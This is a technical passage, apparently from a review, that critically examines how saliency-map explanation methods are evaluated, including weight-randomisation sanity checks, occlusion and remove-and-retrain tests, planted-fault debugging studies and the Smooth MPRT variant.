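### Reading the features below the damage

If the layers below the randomised ones still hold trained features, new upper layers should be able to use them. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) ran this experiment for another purpose. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network on 500 ImageNet classes, where it reached 62.5 per cent accuracy. They then froze the first $n$ layers, replaced the layers above with random ones and trained only the new layers on the same classes.

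With one or two frozen layers, the new network did as well as the original. It did worse with three to six, especially four or five, and nearly as well with seven. The frozen layers still carried the information needed, because the original upper layers had reached 62.5 per cent accuracy using the same activations. Yosinski and colleagues attribute the drop to co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had come to depend on each other during the original training, and retraining the upper layers alone could not restore the match. A newly trained classifier can therefore underestimate what a network retains.

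Yosinski and colleagues also ran the same experiment with frozen random layers. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was near chance from three onwards. Features trained on quite different classes did much better than random ones, even when transferred from man-made objects to natural ones. The upper layers therefore relied mostly on what had been learned. The size of the gap is less certain because the network with three random layers never converged during training, and the researchers note that other settings might have worked better.

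### Trained information inside a shuffled layer

Replacing a layer's weights with new values drawn independently of the old ones removes all trained information from the layer, but procedures that reuse the old weights can preserve much of it. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) measured how much remains after seven kinds of shuffling. For each task, they trained 100 networks with one hidden layer of 64 units to distinguish two classes of MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothes. They did not retrain the networks after shuffling.

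| Scheme | What the shuffle exchanges | Does each connection keep its sign? | Accuracy on the easy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all the weights in a layer | no | chance |
| B | positive weights with positive ones, negative with negative | yes | high |
| C | the weights leaving the same unit | no | chance |
| D | the weights entering the same unit | no | chance |
| E | as in B, but only among weights leaving the same unit | yes | high |
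| F | as in B, but only among weights entering the same unit | yes | high |
| G | the end points of connections, keeping each unit's number of positive and negative ones | no | chance |

The paper concludes that accuracy survives only if a shuffle preserves both the sign of each connection and the sign-specific degree distributions, which record how many positive and negative connections the units have. The second condition is redundant, since leaving every sign in place also leaves these numbers unchanged. Scheme G shows that preserving these numbers alone is not enough. The three successful schemes therefore rearrange only the strengths of the connections.

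A layer treated in this way is still a rough copy of the trained one. If the weights are spread symmetrically around zero, and shuffling makes the new strengths independent of the old ones, the correlation between a trained weight $w$ and its replacement $w'$ is

$$\mathrm{corr}(w,w')=\frac{(\mathrm E|w|)^2}{\mathrm E[w^2]}$$

where $\mathrm E$ denotes the average over the layer. For normally distributed weights this is $2/\pi$, or about 0.64. A full shuffle as in scheme A gives a correlation near zero.

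The results fit the idea that a rough copy may be accurate enough for an easy task but not for a hard one. The easy MNIST task was telling 0 from 7, and the hard one was telling 7 from 9. Before any damage, accuracy was above 98 per cent for every pair of digits. When Jankowski and colleagues replaced each weight by $+1$ or $-1$ according to its sign, the networks for 0 and 3 lost very little accuracy, while those for 1 and 7 fell to around 50 per cent, which is chance for two classes. The order of the pairs by accuracy loss was almost the same under scheme B, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96. The abstract's statement that the signs suffice for high accuracy is therefore too general.

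The poor performance on hard tasks seems to come from the smallest weights. Removing them before reducing the rest to their signs produced a sudden recovery, and at some levels of pruning the signs alone outperformed the original weights pruned to the same level. A tiny weight has little effect in the trained network, so its sign hardly matters. But if shuffling gives the weight a large value, that sign causes a large error.

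Some of those signs may be left over from initialisation rather than learned. *Sign Lock-In* (2026) reports that the signs of randomly initialised weights tend to persist through training in several models, including a 12-block transformer trained on a synthetic language task. If so, an experiment that preserves a trained network's signs also preserves part of its random initialisation. Measuring how much of the surviving accuracy depends on learned signs would require repeating the shuffle with the signs from before training.

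Adding noise to the weights also spares some signs. If weights and noise are both normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations $\sigma$ and $s$, the share of signs that flip is

$$\frac1\pi\arctan\frac s\sigma$$

Adding noise with the same standard deviation as the weights flips only a quarter of their signs. For weights with a standard deviation of 0.06, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 flips 46 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that new random values would give, while noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 flips fewer than 3 per cent. Tests that use moderate noise to randomise a network therefore leave much of its training in place.

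A network can also store what it learns in its biases. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, fixed all of a network's weights at random values and trained only its biases. With 32,000 hidden units, it did about as well as a fully trained network of the same size on most of seven image tasks, using a different set of biases for each. They also proved that a wide enough network of this kind can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs. The biases do this by switching off units that are not needed for the task.

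This is a reason to randomise the biases along with the weights, as *Sanity Checks* did for Inception v3. But the biases in these experiments selected useful units from one particular set of random weights. With newly drawn random weights, the same biases would switch off the wrong units, so biases left over from training probably retain little of the learned function by themselves.

### What untrained networks already do

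The 2 per cent test error that Adebayo and colleagues cited as evidence for the architectural prior comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Alain and Bengio attached a linear classifier, or probe, to each stage of a small convolutional network for MNIST before training the network. The probes' test error fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent across the random layers.

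A linear classifier working directly on MNIST pixels gets roughly 8 per cent of the digits wrong, so over nine tenths are easy to classify without any network. The random layers removed about three quarters of the remaining errors, but the probes had been trained on labelled digits. The result shows that random layers can make the classes easier to separate, but not that an untrained network recognises digits.

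According to Yosinski and colleagues, Jarrett and colleagues reported in 2009 that random filters, followed by rectification, pooling and normalisation, worked almost as well as learned ones on Caltech-101, a small set of object photographs. Those networks had only two or three layers. The near-chance results on ImageNet with three or more random layers suggest that the finding does not extend easily to deeper networks and larger datasets.

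The accuracy a network can reach with mostly random weights also depends strongly on its architecture. Rosenfeld and Tsotsos (2018), in *Intriguing Properties of Randomly Weighted Networks*, left most of a network's weights random and trained the rest for ten epochs (passes through the training data). In one experiment they trained only the scale and shift that batch normalisation applies to each filter. A DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, reached 60.9 per cent accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with 24,000 trained values out of about 800,000. A wide residual network reached only 30.2 per cent. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the DenseNet reached 16.1 per cent and the wide residual network 3.8 per cent. VGG-19 without batch normalisation stayed at chance whenever they trained only some of its filters.

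Rosenfeld and Tsotsos infer that interpreting a network's internal features may be less meaningful than people think, since networks with mostly random features can be nearly as accurate as fully trained ones. But similar accuracy does not show that the features are similar, which would require comparing their responses.

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, made such a comparison. They looked for invariances, that is, changes to an image that leave a unit's response nearly the same. For each unit they searched for a set of images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ that maximises

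$$\sum_i y(x_i)+\alpha\sum_i\log P(x_i)+\lambda\min_{i\ne j}d(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $y$ is the unit's activation, $P$ measures how natural the image looks, and $d$ is the distance between two images. Raising $\lambda$ pushes the images apart. The researchers chose the largest $\lambda$ at which the average activation stayed above 90 per cent of its maximum. A unit that still responds strongly to very different images is highly invariant.

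For the 256 units in one early layer of the trained VGG-19, the smallest distance between any two images grew by a factor of 2 to 100. Some units, for example, responded to a grid pattern wherever its lines fell. In a copy of the network with random weights, the units were far less invariant. Cadena and colleagues conclude that training produced the invariances. They measured $d$ by the activations of the preceding layer, so the distance measure differed between the two networks, which weakens the comparison. They reduced this problem by scaling both distances and activations to 1 at $\lambda=0$.

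Architecture still affected what the networks learned. Cadena and colleagues found much less invariance to a texture's position in the corresponding layers of ResNet-50, which was trained on the same task. An invariance can therefore be absent from random networks and still depend on the architecture, which makes it hard to divide a trained response neatly into learned and architectural parts.

### Separating learning from architecture

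Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, attempted a division of this kind for nine ImageNet networks. They took the small patches of activations that a convolutional layer receives and trained a linear decoder to reconstruct them from the layer's output. The score $R^2$ is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers on new images. They then replaced the layer with a random one, fitted a new decoder and subtracted:

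$$R^2_{\text{trained}}-R^2_{\text{random}}$$

The subtraction is essential because $R^2$ also depends on the sizes of a layer's input and output. In ResNet-50, the layers that expand the number of channels had an $R^2$ of nearly 1 at every depth because they output more numbers than they take in. The difference due to training varied between architectures, so training does not consistently make layers preserve more or less of their input.

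To find which aspect of the trained weights mattered, the researchers gave random layers one trained property at a time. A weight matrix can be written as $W=U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are the input patterns the layer picks out, $\Sigma$ holds their strengths (the singular values), and the columns of $U$ are the output patterns they produce. Copying the trained $U$ and $V$ into a random layer raised the recovery in 11 of 13 models, including networks trained on CIFAR. Copying only the trained strengths tended to lower it. Like the sign experiments, this shows that a layer with many random values can still behave partly like a trained one. But $R^2$ measures how much of the input gets through, which may be unrelated to the features the network uses.

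The weights alone do not reliably show how well a layer has been trained. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested a statistic $\alpha$ that describes how the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ are distributed, and which some researchers expect to lie between 2 and 6 in well-trained layers. Of 10,000 untrained layers, 16.6 per cent fell within this range. Many layers that were reset to their starting values fell far outside it, although the network's accuracy had barely changed.

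A better measurement would follow a particular response from the trained network. Take one unit and record its activation for many images. Then fit a linear decoder that predicts this activation from the same layer of the partly randomised network, and call its score on new images $R^2_P$. Do the same for untrained networks of the same architecture and call the average score $R^2_U$. The subtraction that Spiridonov and colleagues use then becomes a share of what training could have added:

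$$\frac{R^2_P-R^2_U}{1-R^2_U}$$

If the partly randomised network predicts 80 per cent of the variance and untrained networks predict 30 per cent, the share is $0.5/0.7$, or about 0.71. A high share shows that the response was both learned and retained. If $R^2_U$ is already close to 1, the response may survive randomisation, but the architecture is enough to explain it.

The untrained networks should include the one from which training started, because *Sign Lock-In* suggests that part of a trained network's structure was present before training. All the decoders should have the same size and training images, so that a better decoder is not mistaken for a better-preserved feature. In the layers below the randomised ones in a top-down cascade, $R^2_P$ is 1 by construction, so only the gap between $R^2_U$ and 1 remains to be measured.

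## How much an explanation should change when the upper layers are randomised

A network with randomised upper layers still has its trained features below them, so a correct explanation of it may resemble the explanation of the original network. Binder and colleagues used this point to argue against ranking explanation methods by the randomisation test. They started from the finding that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly in tests based on randomising a network from the top down, but beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in tests based on covering parts of the image.

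### Occlusion tests

An occlusion test changes the image and leaves the network intact. The researcher removes the parts that a map scores highest and records how quickly the network's confidence in the class drops. A rapid drop suggests that the network relied on those parts.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, developed a general version of the test. They divided the image into small regions and replaced them one at a time, starting with the most relevant. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements and $f$ is the network's score for the class, the map's result after $L$ steps is

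$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big)\Big\rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote the average over all images. Suppose the score starts at 10, and removing region A costs 4 and removing region B costs 2. A map that ranks A first gets $(0+4+6)/3=3.3$, and a map that ranks B first gets $(0+2+6)/3=2.7$.

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three collections and filled 100 squares per image with random colours, which changed 15.7 per cent of the picture. LRP did best on all three collections, DeconvNet came second and the gradient came last. On one collection the gradient did worse than filling the squares in a random order. DeconvNet came second even though Sixt and colleagues later found that its maps hardly depend on the upper layers, so the two kinds of test already conflicted in 2015.

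Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) describe their own version in the supplement to the conference paper. They used the same three networks and 1,000 ImageNet images as in their randomisation experiments. They made a blurred copy of each image, then replaced the 30 squares that had the highest average score with the matching squares from the copy. The squares were 15 pixels wide in one run and 8 in another. The 30 larger squares cover at most 13 per cent of a $224\times224$-pixel image. Blurring removes texture but preserves colour, so the result looks more natural than patches of random colour.

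Guided Backpropagation and the LRP variants reduced the network's confidence in the class substantially faster than the three gradient-based methods. LRP kept its advantage on 5,000 images from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs that often show several objects. But when the researchers randomised the same three ImageNet networks from the top layer down, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and LRP stayed more similar to the originals, as measured by SSIM.

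The disagreement between the tests surprised Binder and colleagues because they see them as counterparts, one damaging the input in steps and the other damaging the network. They attribute part of it to noise in the gradient maps, which lowers the similarity score. They also argue, for three reasons, that a faithful map should stay partly the same after the upper layers are randomised.

### Pixels to which the lower layers do not respond

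Write the network as

$$f(x)=g\big(\varphi(x);\theta_R\big)$$

where $\varphi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ is the upper part, whose weights $\theta_R$ the researcher randomises. Suppose $\varphi$ gives the same output whatever the brightness of a certain pixel in a smooth lake. The output of $g$ then cannot depend on that pixel either, whether $g$ is trained or random. A faithful explanation should give the pixel a score near zero in both cases.

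For the gradient, the size of the score has a simple bound:

$$\Big|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|\le\Big\|\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial x_i}\Big\|\,\Big\|\frac{\partial g}{\partial\varphi}\Big\|$$

A weak response to a pixel in $\varphi$ therefore limits that pixel's score under any $g$ with moderate slopes. A strong response does not guarantee a high score, because $g$ may not use the pixel.

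These shared low scores raise the similarity just as the black pixels of MNIST digits do. The argument therefore justifies high similarity between absolute scores much more than between signed scores.

To illustrate the effect, Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of a trained VGG-16 and randomised the rest five times. They computed LRP maps for pictures of a tench (a fish), a golf ball and a church. The outline of the fish, the fingers holding it, the ball and the flagstick stood out before and after randomisation, while the lake, the grass and the skin remained unimportant in the maps. They also explained the summed activations of layer 12, which do not depend on the upper layers, and found a similar pattern.

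This evidence consists of three pictures compared by eye. The experiment also used the LRP $\gamma$-rule in the convolutional layers, with $\gamma$ between 1 and 0.01. This rule strengthens positive contributions, so part of the stability could come from the convergence that Sixt and colleagues described. Repeating the experiment with gradient times input, which does not converge, would help to show how much of the stability comes from convergence.

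The argument also weakens as the cascade moves down the network. Once every layer is random, no trained part remains and $\varphi(x)$ is $x$, which responds to every pixel, so no pixel has to stay unimportant. If a map persists after full randomisation, the cause must be something else, such as multiplication by the input, the architectural prior or the rule for the backward pass.

### What a skip connection carries past a random layer

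In a residual block, the signal can bypass the layer that the researcher randomises. Binder and colleagues approximate the layers above the block as linear near the image in question. The output then splits into two terms:

$$\hat f(x;\theta_R)=A(x;\theta_R)+B(x)$$

Here $A$ is what reaches the output through the random layer, and $B$ is what reaches it through the skip connection. If a method explains a sum by adding up the explanations of its terms, its map splits in the same way:

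$$E(\hat f)=E(A)+E(B)$$

Randomisation changes $E(A)$ and leaves $E(B)$ unchanged. If $E(B)$ accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in both full maps, and the old and new versions of $E(A)$ are uncorrelated with $E(B)$ and with each other, a faithful method should produce maps with a correlation of 0.8 before and after randomisation. A method could get a lower correlation only by adding noise or by leaving out part of what the network computes.

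Binder and colleagues tested whether ResNet-34's outputs stay partly the same when they randomised a single convolutional layer in one of its four stages at a time. For three images, they plotted the logits of all 1,000 classes before randomisation against those afterwards and found significant correlations. This is their best evidence that the network itself stays partly the same, because it does not rely on any explanation method.

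They then used LRP to separate the two routes through the last block. The part of the map that came through the skip connection barely changed. The part that came through the weights changed a lot, but it was weaker, so the full map looked much the same as before.

The skip-connection argument holds for independent randomisation, where the layers above the block keep their trained weights. In a cascade from the top, the researcher randomises the final dense layer first, so the signal from the skip connection also passes through random weights and $B$ no longer stays fixed. Binder and colleagues limit their prediction to tests that randomise a single layer, but the conflict they wanted to explain arose in a cascade. In a cascade, a skip connection can help only indirectly, by carrying the pattern of activations from the trained layers past the random blocks.

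### Strongly active units

The remaining argument applies to any ReLU network and concerns the sizes of the activations that $\varphi$ passes to $g$. A unit just above the trained layers has random weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Its inputs include $n_L$ strongly active units and $n_S$ weakly active ones, and every strong unit is at least $K$ times as active as every weak one. $L$ and $S$ are the total contributions of the strong and weak units.

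Theorem 2 of the paper gives the probability that the weak units overtake the strong ones as

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\frac K\gamma,\qquad \gamma=\sqrt{\frac{n_S}{n_L}}$$

In the proof, $L$ and $S$ are sums of independent normal variables, so both are normal with mean zero. The ratio $S/L$ therefore follows a Cauchy distribution. Its scale is the ratio of the two standard deviations, which is at most $\gamma/K$. The probability that $S/L$ exceeds 1 is then at most the expression above.

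| How many times stronger ($K$) | Equal numbers of strong and weak units | Four times as many weak units | Four times as many weak units, comparing averages per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.250 | 0.078 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.121 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.063 | 0.016 |

The last column uses a variant of the theorem that compares the average contribution per unit. This average is closer to what a viewer sees, since a region of a heatmap looks bright if its average score is high. Doubling $K$ only about halves the probabilities, because extreme values are common in a Cauchy distribution.

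The theorem's statement contains a slip in both the preprint and the conference version. It describes the event as $0<L\le S$, but the formula gives twice that event's probability because it also counts the equally likely case where both sums are negative and $S/L\ge 1$. For $K=5$ and equal numbers of strong and weak units, the stated event has a probability of at most 0.031. The value 0.063 is correct as an upper bound on the probability that the weak units' sum is at least as large as the strong units' sum, given that the latter is positive, which is how the proof treats it. The probability reaches this bound when all strong units are equally active and all weak ones are exactly $K$ times weaker.

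Both corrections make overtaking rarer, which strengthens the argument. However, many tests compare absolute scores, so the relevant event is $|S|\ge|L|$. Its probability is twice the value in the table, or up to 0.126 for $K=5$ and equal numbers.

Binder and colleagues also estimated the probabilities from real activations. In each layer of their three networks, they compared the most active 5, 10 or 15 per cent of units with the least active 10 to 50 per cent, averaging over 1,000 images. The probabilities were rather low, and in some layers of ResNet-50 they were close to zero because about half the activations were near zero. These comparisons leave out at least 35 per cent of the units, those with middling activations, which can also contribute a lot to the output.

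### From one unit to a heatmap

Theorem 2 concerns the forward pass. To apply it to explanations, Binder and colleagues need a method's scores to follow the contributions. They consider two inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ that connect only to the same unit, and they require that

$$w_ix_i\ge w_jx_j>0\quad\text{implies}\quad |R_i|\ge|R_j|$$

where $R_i$ is the score of input $i$ and the unit itself has positive relevance. They prove this for gradient times input, for the $\alpha\beta$-rule of LRP and for Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an input over all subsets of the other inputs.

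The plain gradient does not meet the condition. An input of 10 with weight 0.2 contributes 2, and an input of 1 with weight 1 contributes 1, but the first input's gradient is a fifth of the second's. The same example applies to Guided Backpropagation, which also multiplies by the weights. The proof therefore does not cover Guided Backpropagation, one of the main methods whose stability Binder and colleagues wanted to explain. The image recovery that Nie and colleagues derived explains that method's stability better.

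A second gap is that each unit in a real layer feeds many units above it, while Binder and colleagues' result holds, as they acknowledge, for a single neuron. They rely on the heatmaps to show that whole networks behave similarly.

For gradient times input, a short calculation extends the result. At the top trained layer, unit $i$ has the score $x_iu_i$, where $u_i$ is the gradient arriving from above. If the upper layers are wide and random, $u_i$ is approximately normal with mean zero. Now draw the upper layers twice, independently. The logarithms of the absolute scores are $\ln x_i+\ln|u_i|$, and only the first term is the same in both maps. The variance of $\ln|u_i|$ is $\pi^2/8$, so the correlation across the active units is

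$$\frac{v}{v+\pi^2/8}$$

where $v$ is the variance of $\ln x_i$. For $v=1$, a unit one standard deviation above the average is about seven times as active as a unit one standard deviation below it, and the correlation is 0.45. The two maps would have this much in common although the upper layers share nothing. The correlation between the signed scores would be about zero.

The supplement describes another property that can survive randomisation: the scores in every layer have a positive sum. This holds in a ReLU network without positive biases if the logit is positive and the method passes on all the relevance. Two maps with this property both have a positive average, which can raise their SSIM and cosine similarity but not their correlation. The random network's logit must also be positive, which happens only about half the time with a random output layer and no biases.

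### How far to trust the occlusion results

These arguments matter most if Guided Backpropagation and LRP are more faithful than the gradient, and the evidence for that comes from occlusion tests. Binder and colleagues concede that these tests use partly implausible images and that the results depend on how one changes the image. They defend the tests by pointing out that occlusion is applied to the trained network someone might use, while randomisation produces a network that nobody would deploy.

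In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with a constant colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but new networks trained on pictures damaged in this way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed for the task was still in the pictures, so the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such implausible images.

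They therefore proposed retraining the network after each removal, or ROAR (remove and retrain). Under this test, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on small photographs. Accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed, whether Guided Backpropagation or Integrated Gradients chose them.

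Guided Backpropagation's lead may therefore depend on testing without retraining. But ROAR does not settle this, because it measures how much information about the label remains in the image, and a retrained network can use pixels that the original network never used.

Retraining also leaves a bias towards smooth maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that blurring finished maps improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add any information about the network. They attribute this to the shape of the removed area. On a collection of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71 per cent when half the pixels were removed at random, but 28 per cent when a single random rectangle of the same size was removed. Binder and colleagues reduced this bias by averaging every map over squares and replacing whole squares.

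Binder and colleagues' use of blurred patches creates a different bias. Blurring changes a patch full of edges a lot but a patch of smooth lake hardly at all. A method that marks edges will therefore choose patches where blurring has a large effect, even if the method does not depend on the network. Guided Backpropagation's maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector. Binder and colleagues compared only explanation methods, without the edge-detector control that Hooker and colleagues used, so it is unclear how much of Guided Backpropagation's lead comes from edges.

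*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) tried several explanation methods on convolutional networks and vision transformers and found that existing occlusion tests often failed to rank the methods meaningfully. According to *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), Bluecher and colleagues argued in 2024 that implausible occlusions tend to lower a network's confidence by introducing artefacts, while more plausible ones preserve it.

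The two kinds of test may also disagree because they measure different things. Many ImageNet pictures have one main object, and a map that highlights this object for every class can do well in an occlusion test. But the map does not show why the network chose one class over another, and that choice depends on the upper layers. Sixt and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation is insensitive to the class in this way. Binder and colleagues show that a good explanation can remain similar after randomisation, but similarity does not guarantee that an explanation is good.

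Samek, Binder and several of their co-authors also helped to develop LRP. This doesn't invalidate their results, but it makes independent comparisons more valuable.

### A yes-or-no check

Binder and colleagues accept the premise of the randomisation test, that changing a network's weights should change its behaviour and therefore its explanations. But they want the similarity score used only as a yes-or-no check, not to rank methods. In the preprint, they objected only to comparing two methods that both pass the test. That narrower objection would still allow researchers to prefer a method that passes to one that fails.

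A yes-or-no check needs a threshold, and the paper does not give one. If any clear change counts as a pass, an edge detector fails the check, but some very insensitive methods pass. For example, the maps of the $z^+$-rule can change sign when the last layer is randomised, while keeping the same shape. Comparing the maps for two different classes in the intact network would show this insensitivity more directly.

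Binder and colleagues also suggest two ways to make the score more informative. A researcher could first explain the activations of $\varphi$ and then measure changes only at pixels where that explanation is non-zero, which would exclude the pixels that must stay unimportant. In a network with skip connections, they could remove the part of the map that bypasses the random layer and test only the rest. Both corrections depend on the architecture, so the test would no longer be the same for every network.

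## Tests with a known right answer, and repaired randomisation tests

A correct explanation can stay similar after the weights are randomised, and a noisy explanation can change simply because it is noisy. To recognise these cases, researchers need to know what the correct explanation looks like. Nobody knows this for ordinary photographs, but researchers can construct images and labels so that only one part of each image helps with the task.

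### Several objects in one image

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, started from a weakness of MNIST. The digit is the only object in each picture, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. The map for a random network that preserves the structure of the image may highlight it too, in which case the similarity between the two maps is not evidence about the explanation method. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that ImageNet has the same problem, because many of its pictures show a single centred object that matches the label.

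They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST digit. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition, and both reached 99 per cent accuracy on test images. A network can reach that accuracy only by using the right object, so the correct maps for the two networks differ even though the image is the same.

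For a second task, they joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs. One photograph came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and its class was always the label. The other came from a group that included baboon and payphone. They adapted a pretrained ResNet-18 to this task until it was right on about 77 per cent of test pairs, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. For an espresso next to a baboon, the adapted network's maps had positive scores only on the espresso, while the maps for the original pretrained network and for a random ResNet-18 had positive scores on both.

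The third task was to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. For a complete digit, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the network trained on this task and a random one.

The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed on every task where the researchers compared them. Guided Backpropagation probably passed because each labelling rule had its own network. Nie and colleagues found that this method's map shows the patches to which the trained convolutional filters respond. Filters that respond to circles help little in reading digits, so the circle can fade from the map of a network trained on digits even if the method ignores the upper layers. Yona and Greenfeld chose their tasks so that the early layers of trained and random networks would differ.

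Their results therefore refute only the broadest version of the original claim, that Guided Backpropagation gives the same map for a trained and a random network whatever the task. They did not repeat the cascading randomisation from the top layer down, and their evidence is limited to a small number of pictures judged by eye. A stricter test would use one network with two outputs, one for the digit and one for the shape, that share all the lower layers. The analysis by Sixt and colleagues predicts that Guided Backpropagation would give nearly the same map for both outputs.

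Yona and Greenfeld also make a causal argument. They say that the task influences both the image and the trained network, which confounds the comparison. Their remedy is to average the change in the map over all the tasks $t$ to which the image $x$ could belong:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(E(x;w_t)-E(x;w')\big)\,P(t\mid x)$$

where $w_t$ are the weights trained on task $t$ and $w'$ are random weights. But the original test already explains the same image with both networks, and fixing the image blocks any influence of the task through the image. The task matters for a simpler reason, which is that each task produces a different trained network. The differences in the sum can also cancel. A single task on which the map clearly changes is enough to show that a method depends on the weights to some extent, and Yona and Greenfeld themselves think this may be too weak a condition to separate good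 methods from bad ones.

### Planted faults

People often use explanations to find faults in a network. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault and checked whether about 15 explanation methods revealed them. For the first two kinds, they trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs.

| Fault | How the researchers planted it | Result |
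|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | They placed all birds in front of a sky and all dogs in a bamboo forest | Most maps gave high scores to the background |
| Wrong labels | They swapped the labels of 10 per cent of the training images | Maps for the mislabelled images hardly differed from those of a network trained on the right labels (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99) |
| Re-initialised weights | They randomised VGG-16 from the output layer down | Several methods did not respond to changes in the upper layers |
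| Unfamiliar inputs | They gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other images | Many maps looked like those of a network trained on clothing, but the pixel rankings mostly had little in common |

The correct explanation is clearest for the misleading background, because the network also classified 97 per cent of images of empty skies and bamboo forests "correctly". The researchers compared the maps with a mask that gave all the importance to the background. The SSIM was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 methods, but below 0.1 for the two that square noisy gradients or take their variance.

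All the methods reached at least 0.78 with a second mask, which weighted the background by each method's own map of the same background without an animal. This is an easier standard, and an edge detector would also do well on it, since it marks the same background edges with or without an animal in front.

The re-initialised weights imitate a programming error that erases part of a network before use. Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and a mixed-rule version of LRP all failed to reveal the damage to the upper layers. The researchers had no independently known right answer, so they could only compare the maps with those from before the damage. The result agrees with the proof by Sixt and colleagues, but the test has the same weakness as other cascades from the top, because some similarity between the maps from before and after the damage is legitimate.

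Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw images, predicted breeds and maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They rated whether they would recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings with the three methods, in that order, were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier; 2, 2 and 3 for the misleading background; and 1, 2 and 1 for wrong training labels.

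Participants firmly rejected the classifier with a re-initialised top layer because its predictions were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the maps. The misleading background was the only case in which most of them said that the map failed to highlight the part they expected, and even then some recommended the classifier.

Maps would be most useful for this kind of fault, because it can leave the predictions correct, but people were least certain about it. The wrong labels were visible beside the maps, so the study cannot show whether the maps alone would have exposed the re-initialised weights. It also left out all the methods that ignore the upper layers. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely less on the predictions in a field they know nothing about.

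### Smooth MPRT

Tests with a known answer need specially made data. Hedström and colleagues instead tried to repair the randomisation test so that it works on ordinary networks and images. They call the original the Model Parameter Randomisation Test, or MPRT, and propose two new versions.

Smooth MPRT responds to the objection that noise makes an explanation look sensitive to the weights. Before comparing the trained network with the randomised one, it averages each network's maps over $N$ noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does. With $x_i$ for the $i$-th noisy copy, $\rho$ for a similarity measure such as SSIM, $w$ for the trained weights and $w_l$ for the weights after randomisation has reached layer $l$, the score is

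$$q_{\text{smooth}}=\rho\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N E(x_i;w),\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N E(x_i;w_l)\Big)$$

A low score is good, as in the original test. Hedström and colleagues recommend $N=50$. They take the noise level from SmoothGrad, which sets the standard deviation to a fixed share of the range of pixel values. (Their supplement prints 0.2 divided by the range, where the rule calls for 0.2 times the range.)

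Smooth MPRT applied to the gradient is therefore the original test applied to SmoothGrad, and it does not evaluate the single noisy map that a user of the gradient would see. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noise may be a real property of a method, and that removing it before evaluating the method can be misleading. Smooth MPRT also needs 50 times as many explanations as the original test.

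### From the bottom up

Hedström and colleagues start Smooth MPRT at the lowest layer, because randomising from the top leaves trained features in the lower layers, which may keep even a correct map similar to the original. They compared the two orders on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Accuracy fell to chance after one layer in both orders. SSIM generally fell faster from the bottom up, and the gaps between methods narrowed. Guided Backpropagation and LRP's $z^+$-rule, which had seemed almost unaffected by randomisation from the top, responded to randomisation from the bottom. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

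They also used LRP to explain the output of an intermediate layer. Randomising the first layer changed this explanation, but randomising the last layer did not. They take this as a sign that the bottom-up order disrupts the network more thoroughly. However, randomising the last layer could not have changed the explanation, because an intermediate layer's output never depends on the layers above it.

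The bottom-up order solves one problem but creates another, because it can't reveal whether a method ignores the upper layers. Such a method's map still changes as soon as the bottom layer is randomised. By the time the randomisation reaches the upper layers, the map is already too different to show whether they matter. Randomising every layer at once hides the same defect.

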